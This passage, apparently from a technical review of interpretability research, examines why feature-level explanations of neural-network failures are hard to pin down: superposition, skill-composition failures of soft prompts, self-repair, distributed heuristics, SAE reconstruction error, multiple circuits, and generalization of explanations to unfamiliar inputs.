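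Stevinson and colleagues controlled this interference by placing a layer of adjustable width just before the output. In an artificial task with as many dimensions as classes, the network learned class directions at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. In another test, they kept one class's direction at right angles to all the others, and attacks between the remaining classes did not change the inputs for that class. In narrower networks, they could calculate the most effective attack from the directions alone, and the attacks that an optimizer found had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 with it.

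Stevinson and colleagues also tested image classifiers with ten classes. An attack that makes a classifier label a truck as a car also changes the scores for other classes, such as horse and ship. When the classifier had a layer of two dimensions, the overlap between class directions predicted these side effects well (a correlation of 0.89). With ten dimensions the correlation fell to 0.16, but attacks still succeeded, so overlap between the class directions is not the only cause. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability.

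These experiments show that overlap can cause failures, at least in small networks. They provide less evidence about how often it does so on unfamiliar inputs that nobody designed to do harm. An attacker searches for the worst possible set of features, but nobody selects the features that a question about a Dutch city activates.

### Locating the error

The red square example shows why such a failure is hard to classify. In the layer that stores them, "red" and "square" both have the correct strength of 1, so neither feature is faulty. But a researcher who defines "red" as the later neuron that detects it will find that neuron inactive on a red shape and call the feature faulty.

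The interaction formula also leaves the type of failure ambiguous, because it gives different results before and after the threshold. Before the threshold, the reading for "red" is 1 with "red" alone, −0.6 with "square" alone, 0.4 with both and 0 with neither, so the interaction is 0.4 − 1 + 0.6 + 0 = 0. "Square" lowers the reading by 0.6 whether or not "red" is present, which fits the definition of a misweighted feature. After the threshold, the detector is on for "red" alone and off in the other three cases, so the interaction is 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1, and the failure looks like a faulty combination.

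Misweighting is the most useful description here because it identifies what to repair and predicts other failures. "Square" should have no weight in the reading of "red", and reading along (1, 0.75) removes that weight without changing either feature. Any other feature with a cosine below −0.5 should hide "red" in the same way. But in a crowded layer, a reading direction changed to exclude "square" may pick up another feature, so repairing one combination breaks another. The failure is then due more to the number of features sharing the layer than to any one weight.

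Blaming particular features is harder still when the interference comes from many of them. Three active features that each have a cosine of −0.2 with "red" would reduce its reading to 0.4, and removing any one of them would repair the failure by raising the reading to 0.6. If the same interference came from 30 features with cosines of −0.02, a researcher would have to remove six of them to bring the reading back above 0.5, and any of the 593,775 possible sets of six would work.

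## Failures for which no local cause has been found

A search that finds no cause is hard to interpret, because it can miss a cause made up of many weak overlaps. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) describes a failure that persisted through an unusually long series of controls and internal searches, none of which found a common cause.

### Two skills in one prompt

The study used soft prompts to teach language models new skills. A soft prompt is a block of learned vectors that takes the place of words in the prompt. Each block had 20 vectors, and training adjusted only these vectors, not the model's weights. One block makes the model move the first digit of a string to the end, so 26647378 becomes 66473782. Another makes it swap neighbouring digits. With both blocks in front of the input, the model should shift and then swap, which gives 66747328.

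The models almost never applied two skills correctly in one call. The tests covered six digit skills on four models and six skills for editing records on three. Mean accuracy on combined tasks was at most 7.6% when the model had to apply both skills in one call, but between 88.2% and 100% when it applied the first skill in one call and the second in another. The 88.2% figure comes from a model in which one block had failed to learn its skill, and it rises to 98.1% without that set of blocks.

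Using two calls allows more computation and writes out the intermediate result, so this gap alone does not show that the blocks interfere. But when the digit skills were combined with operations that the models could already perform and that had appeared beside those skills in training, median accuracy was 100%. The models can therefore carry out two operations in one call, and whether they fail depends on which blocks are combined.

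The wrong answers don't point to one mechanism. Most wrong digit strings didn't match what either skill would produce alone, and those that did usually matched the second skill. In record editing, by contrast, the first edit appeared in 60–72% of outputs and the second in 10–30%.

### Gaps, random blocks and replacement partners

The second skill (B) might harm the first (A) merely by standing between A and the digits. To test this, the researchers left B out and changed the position numbers so that the model treated the digits as 20 places further from A. All 66 blocks tested had worked at least 80% of the time without this gap. With it, A's effect appeared less than 20% of the time for 63 of them. Ordinary prompts contain no such gap, so the test shows that the skills are fragile, but not how much distance contributes to the real failure.

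They then retrained the skills with random vectors or neutral text inserted into half the examples. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, all 18 retrained blocks kept working after 20 random vectors. But in 73 of 81 cases, a trained B still suppressed A, and median accuracy on the combined tasks was 0.3%.

Trained vectors are longer than the random ones used in that test, and the extra length might cause the failure. The researchers therefore replaced B with a random block that had the same number of vectors, each as long as its counterpart in B. In two Qwen models, A survived this block but not the real B in 25 and 23 of 27 pairs, so the number and length of the vectors can't explain those failures. In the other two models, only 9 and 12 pairs showed this contrast, mostly because the random block also suppressed A.

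The hardest control result to explain came from training skills together. When the researchers retrained each skill alongside fixed blocks for other skills, median accuracy with those partners reached 98.0% in one model and 95.3% in another. They then replaced each partner with a separately trained block that performs the same operation. Every replacement scored at least 90% alone, but median accuracy on the combined tasks fell to 12.7% and 0.5%.

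An explanation that uses only features such as "swap neighbouring digits" does not easily account for the effect of exchanging the two blocks. If both blocks activated that feature in the same way and did nothing else, exchanging them would make no difference. They must differ in some way that has little effect when each works alone, and nobody has identified that difference.

Soft prompts are also an unusual kind of input. The researchers gave a 7-billion-parameter model written instructions with worked examples in place of the learned blocks. For 16 of the 18 pairs of skills that edit different fields, one call did about as well as two, whereas the learned blocks interfered with each other in all 18. The instructions supplied extra information, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the failure may come largely from training the vectors separately, and it is a poor basis for estimating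 how often ordinary failures lack a local cause.

### What the internal searches found

The researchers next tried to restore the missing behaviour by taking activations from a run in which A worked and inserting them into a failing run, at one layer and at positions after both blocks. A "case" in the table is one pair of skills from one training run in one model, except in the row on attention heads, where it is a single skill.

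| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Transplant, with the best source and site chosen for each case | 19 of 30 cases gained at least 10 points |
| Transplant, with one fixed source and site per model | 7 of 39 cases beat every control |
| Averaging out the coordinates that best reveal A | A still worked in 32 of 32 cases |
| Steering along directions linked to success | No case restored |
| Blocking attention to B in every layer | A still missing in 22 of 22 cases |
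| Blocking attention to B in early layers only | 0 of 22 cases restored |
| Looking for 16 or fewer heads that A needs | Found for 5 of 21 skills |
| Wider search of single sites in the largest model | 1 of 8 cases restored |
| Transplanting a band of layers in the largest model | 1 of 5 cases restored |

The 19 successes show that a failing run can often be corrected at a single site. In 18 of them, the transplant also did clearly better than one from a run with a different skill in place of A. But the best site varied from case to case. The fixed-site test scored only the first digit instead of the whole answer, so its 7 of 39 can't be compared directly with the 19 of 30 here.

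In 12 of the 19 successes, the source run's answer determined the correct answer for the failing run. For example, the task in the source run might be to shift the digits and mark odd ones with 1 and even ones with 0, while the task in the failing run was the same with 0 and 1 exchanged. Such a transplant may have supplied a nearly finished answer without restoring the step that failed.

Blocking attention to B removes the influence of its content but leaves a gap of 20 positions, which amounts to the empty gap that had suppressed A before. So this intervention alone cannot show whether B's content does the harm.

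After the empty gap, A's effect on the output had almost vanished, but the heads A depended on still gave A's block 90–100% of their normal attention. Loss of attention therefore doesn't explain this failure, though the heads may have copied something different.

*When Skills Fail to Compose* warns that a failed search for a local cause rules out only the interventions tried and does not show that the mechanism is distributed. The cause could lie in interactions across the network or at an untested site, or the interventions themselves could have disturbed the computation. The researchers searched by position, layer, head, coordinate and probe direction, so a search over SAE features could still find a local cause.

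### Backups and counterweights

A search can miss a component because other components compensate for its removal, a phenomenon called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that knocking out one attention layer increased the effect of another. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) also found self-repair in the later layers of several models, but described it as imperfect and noisy.

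In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much backup components can hide the effect of deleting others. They used sentences in which GPT-2 small has to name Mary as the person John gave a drink to. Three attention heads copy "Mary" to the output, and the score for "Mary" normally exceeds the score for "John" by 2.57. Deleting all three heads lowers this lead by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Deleting all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

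To find such backups, Gong and colleagues compute for each component

growth = effect of deleting it after the main heads are gone − effect of deleting it in the intact model.

A fully dormant backup might have an effect of 2 when the components it backs up are deleted and 0 in the intact model, so its growth is 2. An irrelevant component has an effect of 0 in both cases. Gong and colleagues prove that scores computed for single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish the two. In GPT-2 small, their method ranked a backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure fell to about 40% when they instead deleted three other heads whose removal did similar damage, so the method had found backups specific to the heads deleted in the original test.

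Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that a component can appear to step in without ever switching on. Their four models had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the signal for the answer. They varied the strength λ of this signal from 1 (normal) through 0 (removed) to −1 (reversed), and measured how much later components contributed to the right answer. The contributions roughly followed a straight line:

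contribution = own + γλ.

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. If own is 0 and γ is −1, the component contributes −1 in the normal run and 0 once the main signal is removed. If the main signal contributed 3, removing it lowers the score by only 2. The drop is smaller because the component no longer lowers the score, though this can look like compensation for the loss. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two others fairly well. The evidence comes from one task and one answer position, although seven of the ten GPT-2 heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test behaved the same way.

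Both studies examined correct behaviour, but the same effects could distort the results of a repair test. If a feature is too weak and a researcher raises its contribution by 1, counterweights with a combined slope of −0.8 would cancel most of the change and make the feature look irrelevant. A backup could also reproduce a wrong answer after a researcher removes the answer's main source. Basu and colleagues suggested that their triage corrections may have failed because later layers compensated for them. Measuring the later components before and after each correction would test that suggestion.

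### Many small rules

A behaviour may also depend on so many parts that no single one matters much. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama 3 8B completes "226 − 68 =". They found a neuron that is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, and each slightly raises the score of the correct answer, 158. About 200 neurons in each middle and late layer were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. The researchers classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation as following simple rules of this kind, and called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

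Such a system can give a wrong answer even when every rule recognises its pattern correctly. In an invented example, the leading candidates are 158, which is correct, and 168. Rules for "between 150 and 180" and "ends in 8" support both equally. A rule for "between 140 and 160" adds 0.5 to 158, but a rule for "first number in the 220s" adds 0.6 to 168, so the model answers 168. A small change to any one of a great many neurons would correct the answer, but few of those changes would help with the next sum.

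The more recent *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests that the rules may partly be fragments of larger circuits that each handle one digit. A neuron for results that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 may reflect the last digit, since such results end in 4 or 9. A neuron for a range of results may reflect the higher digits. If so, answering 168 instead of 158 could come from a fault in the circuit for the tens digit, which is a far more local cause than a bad balance among thousands of rules. The supporting analysis is small and qualitative, so it is too early to choose between the two descriptions.

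The cause of a failure can be spread across many neurons without involving the whole network. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) cites evidence that ablating a sparse set of arithmetic neurons ruins arithmetic but leaves many other abilities comparatively intact. Researchers may be able to identify the few thousand neurons that produced an error without being able to trace it to any one of them.

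### What the dictionary leaves out

A search over SAE features can't reach the reconstruction error

e = x − x̂,

because a cause inside e has no feature that a researcher could turn up or down. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear function of x could predict about half of this error vector and more than 90% of its length. They also found that larger SAEs mostly struggle in the same contexts as smaller ones. A bigger dictionary of the same type may therefore miss the same cause again.

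Any part of the error that a linear function can predict may consist of ordinary feature directions that the SAE failed to learn. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) adopts this hypothesis for a significant share of the error and studies SAEs trained on a single domain. If the hypothesis is right, an SAE trained on medical text might capture the cause of a medical failure when a general SAE does not. The rest of the error may be of a kind that no set of feature directions would capture.

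Researchers can test whether the error term e contains a cause without identifying that cause. They would insert e from a successful run into the failing run and leave every named feature unchanged. If the model then gave the right answer, the dictionary must have missed something relevant. In the Claude 3.5 Haiku case, activity outside the dictionary did interact with the refusal feature, so such an omission is a practical possibility.

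### Several circuits for one behaviour

Sometimes a search produces too many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every circuit in it, and 85 of the circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each could be read as a system of logic gates in an average of about 536 ways, most of them incompatible. Two different algorithms also passed the causal tests perfectly, matching the network in 159 ways in all.

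The number of explanations grew with the size of the network and fell as the number of tasks it learned at once rose to about four. Méloux and colleagues concede that large language models might not have the problem, but say that anyone who believes this has to show why it would disappear.

In GPT-2, too, different circuits can perform the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for circuits that choose the right name in sentences like those about Mary and John, with a penalty for reusing connections. They found one with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289, which share only 96. Each circuit got every answer right with the rest of the model's connections switched off.

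When the researchers switched off the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to about 46%, although more than 90% of the second circuit's connections remained, so the two circuits are not simply independent copies. A circuit that can do the task in isolation may not describe what the whole model does.

Different circuits may also carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models. The circuits varied with the frequency of the words in the prompts, but in all except the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of their performance. By contrast, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers therefore have to test whether two circuits are equivalent, because comparing their connections isn't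 enough to tell.

A search for one shared site can find nothing either because a failure has several sufficient causes or because it has no local cause. The best transplant sites in the soft-prompt study varied between cases, which is compatible with either explanation.

### From "not found" to "not there"

A failure to find a local cause is the strongest evidence when researchers have tried every combination within a stated limit. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, did this for groups of 12 neurons. One question, whose answer was "Scar", the villain of *The Lion King*, required the model to first identify the hero, Simba. For each of the group's 4,096 subsets, Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from a simpler question whose answer is "Simba". Replacing four neurons' activations was enough to make one model prefer "Simba", while two other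 models needed seven and eight. Replacing those of 12 random neurons did not change the preferred answer on any question.

Across three models, the full group of neurons changed the preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change it. In the remaining four of the 32 cases, no subset changed the answer, which justifies concluding that the cause was not among those 12 neurons. Testing every subset of 40 neurons would take about a trillion runs.

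Yavuz turned right answers into wrong ones. A study of failures could do the reverse and plot the share of errors repaired against the number of features changed. The useful part of the curve comes before a whole layer is replaced, since that would trivially repair every error that has a successful counterpart. The cause is local if three features repair 80% of the errors, and spread out if the same share takes 3,000. If the curve stays low until the researchers also replace the SAE's error term, the SAE's dictionary doesn't adequately capture the cause.

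The curve needs a second line for random features from the same layers with similar activity, and it should be tested on new errors that were not used to choose the features. Even these controls may not be enough. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero and reduced a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Yet giving the 12 neurons their values from questions about other countries changed almost nothing. Their activity was nearly constant across questions, so there was no sign that they carried information about the particular question. A repair study should therefore also insert values from unrelated successful runs.

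The search method itself has to be tested. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules, confirmed that the rules used different components, and checked that their method detected the difference. They also calculated the smallest effect that their main test could reliably detect. Someone looking for the cause of a failure could damage ten features in a working model and see whether the search finds them. If it doesn't, then finding no cause for the original failure is not evidence against a cause of that size.

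The number of errors tested also limits the conclusion, because a method that repairs none of n independent errors could still have a true success rate of up to about 3/n (at 95% confidence). For the 22 soft-prompt cases in which blocking early attention to B restored nothing, this limit is about 14%, and the real one is higher because the cases share skills. Lowering it to 1% would take about 300 independent errors. A successful study could then report, for example, that no set of up to three features from a list of 50 candidates repairs more than 1% of such errors, though a different dictionary could still contain a feature that does.

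## Whether feature-level explanations hold on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers usually find features on familiar inputs and then use them to explain failures on unfamiliar ones. They also fit their tools to data, so a sparse autoencoder, a probe or a circuit can fail to generalize just as a network can. If a feature seems to stop working on an unfamiliar input, the cause may be the tool used to find it.

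Suppose a network represents redness in the first number of its activations and daylight in the second. Researchers train an SAE on pictures in which red things appear only by day. Its encoder adds half of the first number to half of the second, and marks "red" as present if the sum is above 0.6:

| Picture | Activations | Encoder's sum | "Red" according to the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing red, at night | (0, 0) | 0 | absent |
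| Nothing red, by day | (0, 1) | 0.5 | absent |
| Something red, by day | (1, 1) | 1 | present |
| Something red, at night (unfamiliar) | (1, 0) | 0.5 | absent |

The SAE's encoder is correct on every familiar picture. In night pictures it fails to detect red, even though the network represents red at full strength, so a researcher who relies on the SAE will wrongly conclude that the network's red feature is faulty. A repair test might not expose the mistake. Suppose the network fails at night because it gives red too little weight in its answer, and daylight cues normally compensate. Strengthening the network's representation of red would then restore the right answer and seem to confirm that red had been missing.

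### Simplified models that stop matching

An explanation in terms of a few features is a simplified model of the network, which researchers can run to test the explanation. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues did this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), using small transformers that predict closing brackets. The training strings contained 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep. The networks seemed to compute each bracket's depth in the first layer, then attend to the most recent open bracket in the second.

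Friedman and colleagues simplified that second attention step by reducing its queries and keys to their main directions. Four directions were enough to reproduce nearly all of a network's predictions on familiar bracket structures. On unfamiliar structures, the original networks were still almost perfect, but the simplified versions often gave different answers. Someone who had studied only the simplified versions would have predicted failures that did not occur.

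Another simplification led to the opposite mistake. It used a rule that does not depend on any data, giving all the attention to the bracket with the highest score. The simplified networks matched the originals on unfamiliar structures, but did slightly better on strings nested more than ten deep, where the originals got about 75% right. The originals sometimes gave the right bracket the most attention but still failed because too much attention went to other brackets, and the simplification removed this cause of error.

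Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger networks they trained to complete Java code. The gaps were widest for tasks that need precise attention, such as repeating a name used earlier in a function. When the researchers simplified one attention head that seemed to do this copying, the network kept its prediction in 75% of the Java cases but in as few as 61% of cases in another programming language. Deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference, perhaps because real code contains other clues to the correct bracket.

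Neuroscientists have had the same problem. Some neurons in the retina respond only to an object that moves differently from its background, so experiments with simple bars and grids could not have revealed what they do.

For an SAE, the equivalent test is to replace the activations x with the reconstruction x̂ on inputs the model gets wrong. If the model then makes different errors, the reconstruction has lost or altered something that matters to the failure. Low reconstruction error on ordinary text can't replace this test, because four directions also looked sufficient on familiar brackets.

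### One name for several features

Sometimes a feature fails on unfamiliar inputs because researchers gave it too broad a name. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) searched about 131,000 features of a Gemma 2 chat model for ones that mark whether a question can be answered. They used passages followed by questions, some of which the passage did not answer. The best features classified about 80% of new questions of this kind correctly, compared with about 90% for a linear probe.

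They then tried the same features on other kinds of question. Some gave the values of n and u and asked for n × t, and others asked for the age of a celebrity or an unknown person. In a late layer, several features did well on the equations and a few did well on the celebrities, but the features did badly on a set of yes-or-no questions. The probe did badly on the celebrities. Combining several features improved the results on passages, but elsewhere it did no better than the best single feature.

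Heindrich and colleagues did find good features for the other questions in an earlier layer when they searched with those questions, but these were not the features they had selected using the passages. The failure therefore came more from how features were chosen than from the dictionary. A feature that is inactive when t has no value is faulty if it represents "this can't be answered", but may be correct if it represents "the passage does not contain the answer".

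The model may well have no general feature for answerability. The study can't show whether it needs one, because Heindrich and colleagues compared features with labels and not with whether the model answered. A feature could fail to transfer while the model handles the new questions well by other means.

### Combinations that the dictionary has not seen

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested dictionaries against known features by making artificial activations from features they chose. Each example has a few active features with strengths between 0 and 1, which a fixed matrix compresses into fewer dimensions. In the simplest version, the training data pair feature A with B and B with C, while the test data pair A with C. A classifier must decide whether the strength of A is above 0.5. If it relies partly on B, it can do well in training, where A never appears without B, and then fail on the test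 pair.

The researchers compared SAEs with sparse coding, an older method that finds the few features active in each input with the compressed-sensing search. An SAE's encoder replaces this search with a single calculation learned from the training data, so one might expect it to struggle with new combinations of features.

With the true dictionary, the search classified about 97% of the new combinations correctly, whether there were 50 features or 10,000, so superposition alone did not make these features unreadable. The SAEs did much worse. To test whether the encoder was the cause, Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced an SAE's encoder with the search and kept its dictionary. This barely helped, because many of the dictionary's directions were wrong. The encoder may also have been poor, but fixing it alone would not have been enough.

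Learning a good dictionary is hard for the older method too. With up to 500 features, a version that learned its own dictionary got 92% of new combinations right, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With 5,000 features, the directions it learned had a cosine of only about 0.25 with the true ones, and SAEs recovered the features about equally badly. Only about 6% of such a direction's squared length lies along the intended feature. If a researcher steered along it, the other 94% could change the answer for unrelated reasons, so neither a successful repair nor a failed one would show much about whether that feature caused the failure.

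More training data helped the older method with 100 features, but it did not close the gap for SAEs. But the artificial features are simpler than a language model's, and the tests on real models did not include new combinations. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, all using familiar kinds of text, sparse coding averaged 95.8%, a linear probe 95.6% and an SAE 94.6%. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural language. Without one, the size of this problem in real dictionaries is unknown.

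### Features in random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites reports that SAEs and circuit searches, like probes and causal tests, can find plausible explanations in networks with random weights. The title of one study in this area states its conclusion: *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025).

Layers with random weights scramble their input but preserve many of the differences between inputs. If the word "red" always enters a random network as the same vector, the activations it produces will often share a pattern that a sparse autoencoder can find. The resulting feature may have a sensible label even though the network was never trained.

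Comparing the network with 20 randomized copies is enough for a basic statistical test. If the real network scores higher than all of them, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. For narrower questions, researchers can randomize a single block to see what it contributes, or compare the finished network with a partly trained one to see whether the feature appeared late in training. They can also shuffle the labels to see how well a probe would do by fitting noise.

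These controls can show that an explanation reflects something the network learned, but not that it will hold on new inputs. The simplified bracket models closely described trained networks but still diverged from them outside the training data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that explanations fitting the same observations equally well can differ without limit in their predictions about unseen data. Researchers with two such explanations should therefore look for inputs on which the predictions differ and test the network on those inputs.

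### Testing whether a mechanism is still at work

The best evidence that explanations can hold on unfamiliar inputs comes from Huang and colleagues. They started with tasks for which other researchers had proposed an algorithm and shown that a language model roughly follows it. They then predicted whether the model's answer to an unfamiliar input was right by checking whether it was still following the algorithm, a method they call counterfactual simulation.

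One of the tasks is to choose the right name in sentences like those about Mary and John. The algorithm has a variable for the position of the right name, which is either "first" or "second". The method has four steps:

1. Using familiar sentences, find the directions in the activations that carry this variable. Swapping the activations along these directions between two sentences should change the chosen name as the algorithm predicts.
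2. Run the model on an unfamiliar sentence, such as one in another language, and record the activations along the same directions.
3. Insert them into the model's run on a familiar sentence that it gets right. If the recorded value means "second", the model should now choose the second name in the familiar sentence.
4. Repeat this with many familiar sentences. If the model usually gives the expected name, predict that its answer to the unfamiliar sentence was right, and otherwise that it was wrong.

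If a value works in many other sentences, the model probably computed it in the normal way. If it doesn't, the model probably reached its answer by some other, less reliable route. The method needs no examples of errors. But if researchers work out the expected value from the model's own answer, the method could miss a simple faulty feature, because a model that confuses the two positions but represents the wrong one clearly will pass.

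Huang and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on five tasks, each with two changes that lowered the model's accuracy. Counterfactual simulation predicted errors best in eight of the ten cases. The table shows six of the ten, including at least one for each task. The last three columns give the AUROC, which is 0.5 for random guessing. The "confidence" column uses the probabilities the model assigned to its answer, and the probe uses the model's activations at the last word of the prompt.

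| Task and change | Model's accuracy (%) | Simulation | Confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? New currency format | 96 → 91 | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Choosing a name: another language | 98 → 83 | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Recalling facts: another language | 90 → 86 | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.808 |
| Recalling facts: different worked examples | 90 → 78 | 0.931 | 0.739 | 0.858 |
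| Exam questions: distracting text | 65 → 55 | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |
| Following an instruction: new wording | 97 → 92 | 0.772 | 0.739 | 0.648 |

The probe scored 0.955 on familiar price questions but 0.627 on those with the new currency format. When the researchers reworded the sentences about names, another probe of this kind fell from 0.822 to 0.444, which is worse than guessing. It had presumably learned to recognize something that accompanied right answers in the familiar wording but wrong ones in the new wording.

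Counterfactual simulation had little advantage on the exam questions, and on familiar ones it scored slightly lower than the model's confidence (0.785 against 0.810). The questions range from law to abstract algebra and share little except their multiple-choice format. The algorithm therefore describes only a small part of how the model answers them, and most errors presumably arise in the rest.

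Huang and colleagues also found that changing certain activations in early layers strongly affected the model's answers, even though those activations were poor predictors of failure. The model probably computes them correctly whether or not it makes an error later. In the name task, for example, it might identify both names every time but sometimes select the wrong one.

### Patterns that predict without causing

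Counterfactual simulation requires researchers to run the model on the unfamiliar input first. Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried to predict how networks would treat a new kind of input by examining them only on familiar inputs. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, or had neither property. A network could therefore classify them all by counting brackets or by checking the nesting.

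The two rules disagree about strings such as "())(", which has two opening and two closing brackets in an order that does not nest. All 270 networks classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly, but on these new strings some counted brackets, some checked the nesting, and others went by the first bracket. The first-bracket rule would have failed on half of the familiar strings in one class, so the networks that used it on new strings did not rely on it there. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule was left over from early training and that these networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs.

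A network can check nesting by tracking depth, the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. In "())(" the depths are 1, 0, −1 and 0, and the negative number reveals the error. Some networks had attention heads that separated positions with negative depth from the rest. Networks with heads that did this on familiar strings were more likely to apply the nesting rule to the new ones.

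Li and colleagues tested whether these heads carry out the rule by making every head in a network attend equally to all positions. As expected, networks whose heads had picked out negative depths in the new strings became worse at checking nesting. But many networks had heads that favoured whichever sign matched the depth at the end of the string, and these networks improved. Their attention patterns had predicted the nesting rule even though they made the networks worse at applying it. Because the researchers changed all the heads at once, they could not measure the effect of any particular one.

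The same experiment suggests caution about repair tests. Equalizing the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.5% on average but had large effects on the new ones, and the two effects were only weakly correlated across networks (0.24). Li and colleagues think that backup circuits hide the damage on familiar inputs and become unreliable elsewhere. If so, a researcher who ablates a feature on familiar data and sees no effect has learned little about its role in failures on unfamiliar inputs. That role can also change with the input. About a quarter of the heads that matched the final sign on familiar strings picked out negative depths on the new ones.

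Such a correlation is also hard to use on a large language model. Li and colleagues could find it because they had hundreds of similar networks that generalized in different ways. A company usually has only one version of its newest model, and nobody knows which patterns in it correlate with which behaviour.

### Signatures of a wrong step

Researchers can get many examples from a single model by studying separate steps of its reasoning. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) replaced the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B with transcoders and made an attribution graph for each step the model wrote. They summarized each graph with statistics such as the number of active features, the strength of their activations, and the density of their connections. They then trained a classifier on these statistics to tell correct steps from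 wrong ones.

On arithmetic, the classifier's AUROC was 92.5%, compared with 76.5% for the best method that did not use graphs. The next table shows its results when trained on one kind of problem and tested on another. The word problems come from GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics questions.

| Trained on | Logic (%) | Arithmetic (%) | Word problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
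| Arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| Word problems | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| All three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |
| Best method without graphs | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |

Only one of the six transfers beat the best method without graphs, and two were worse than guessing. The graphs contain information about errors, but there seems to be no general pattern of faulty reasoning that carries over from sums to word problems. A classifier trained on all three kinds of problem did well on each, but all three were then familiar. Even when trained and tested on word problems, a classifier would have to flag about 80% of the correct steps to catch 95% of the wrong ones.

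Zhao and colleagues could use a graph's statistics to decide where to look for the feature that went wrong, although the statistics do not identify it. In one case, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then calculated 7 × 14 when it should have added 7 first. The graph contained a strongly active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set this feature to zero, the model calculated 14 + 7 = 21 and then reached the right answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that had been too weak.

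These repairs are more specific than the classifier's score, because each comes with a reason the change should help. The expression does contain a multiplication, however, so the feature may have been correct but too influential at that step. Two case studies also can't show how often this approach works. A larger test would apply it to every step the classifier flags and compare the results with those of changing random features of similar strength.

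### More active features on misspelt text

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) propose in *At the Edge of Understanding* that unfamiliar inputs have a common effect on a model's activations, in which case researchers might not need to know the mechanism at all. They trained a small GPT-2 model, and SAEs for its layers, on simple stories without typos. When they misspelt one letter in every word of a story, nearly 30% more SAE features became active over the course of the story. In Llama 3.1 8B, typos in 5% of words lowered accuracy on exam questions from 66.7% to 51.0%, and the number of active features also rose.

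Suresh and colleagues interpret the extra features as spurious concepts that the model infers from the damaged text. If they are right, many faulty features appear at once on unfamiliar inputs. But the SAE for the small model was not trained on typos either. It may need many features to approximate unfamiliar activations, even if the model itself represents none of those concepts.

A simpler problem is that the count includes every feature that becomes active anywhere in the story, so more varied text could raise it even if the number of features active on each letter stayed the same. For example, a story that contains "the" ten times becomes more varied if the word is misspelled in ten ways. The small model processes one character at a time, so typos did not change how it divided the text. Llama processes larger pieces, and a typo can split a word into several of them, each with its own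 features.

Some evidence does suggest that the SAE registers something about the model. Suresh and colleagues gave each text a score that combines the SAE's reconstruction error with the activity of rare features:

score = ‖x − x̂‖²/s + Σ zᵢ ln((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

Here s is the median error on the SAE's training data, zᵢ is the strength of feature i, and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which that feature is active. A feature active on 1% of examples has a weight of ln 99, or about 4.6, and one active on half has a weight of 0. Misspelling half the words raised the average score by about 8%. When the researchers fine-tuned the small model on misspelt stories, high-scoring stories reduced its final loss by over 3% more than the lowest-scoring ones. The loss is a property of the model, so the score must be related to what the model hasn't learned. However, high-scoring stories may just contain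 more disruptive typos.

They also tried to remove the extra activity by fine-tuning Llama so that its SAE features on error-filled speech transcripts moved towards their average on clean text. The share of questions it answered exactly right rose from 49.5% to 58.3% on the transcripts, but it also rose from 60.0% to 67.9% on clean text, which had no transcription errors to cause spurious features. The gap between the two shrank only from 10.5 to 9.6 percentage points, so most of the improvement must have another explanation, such as a better fit to the format of the questions.

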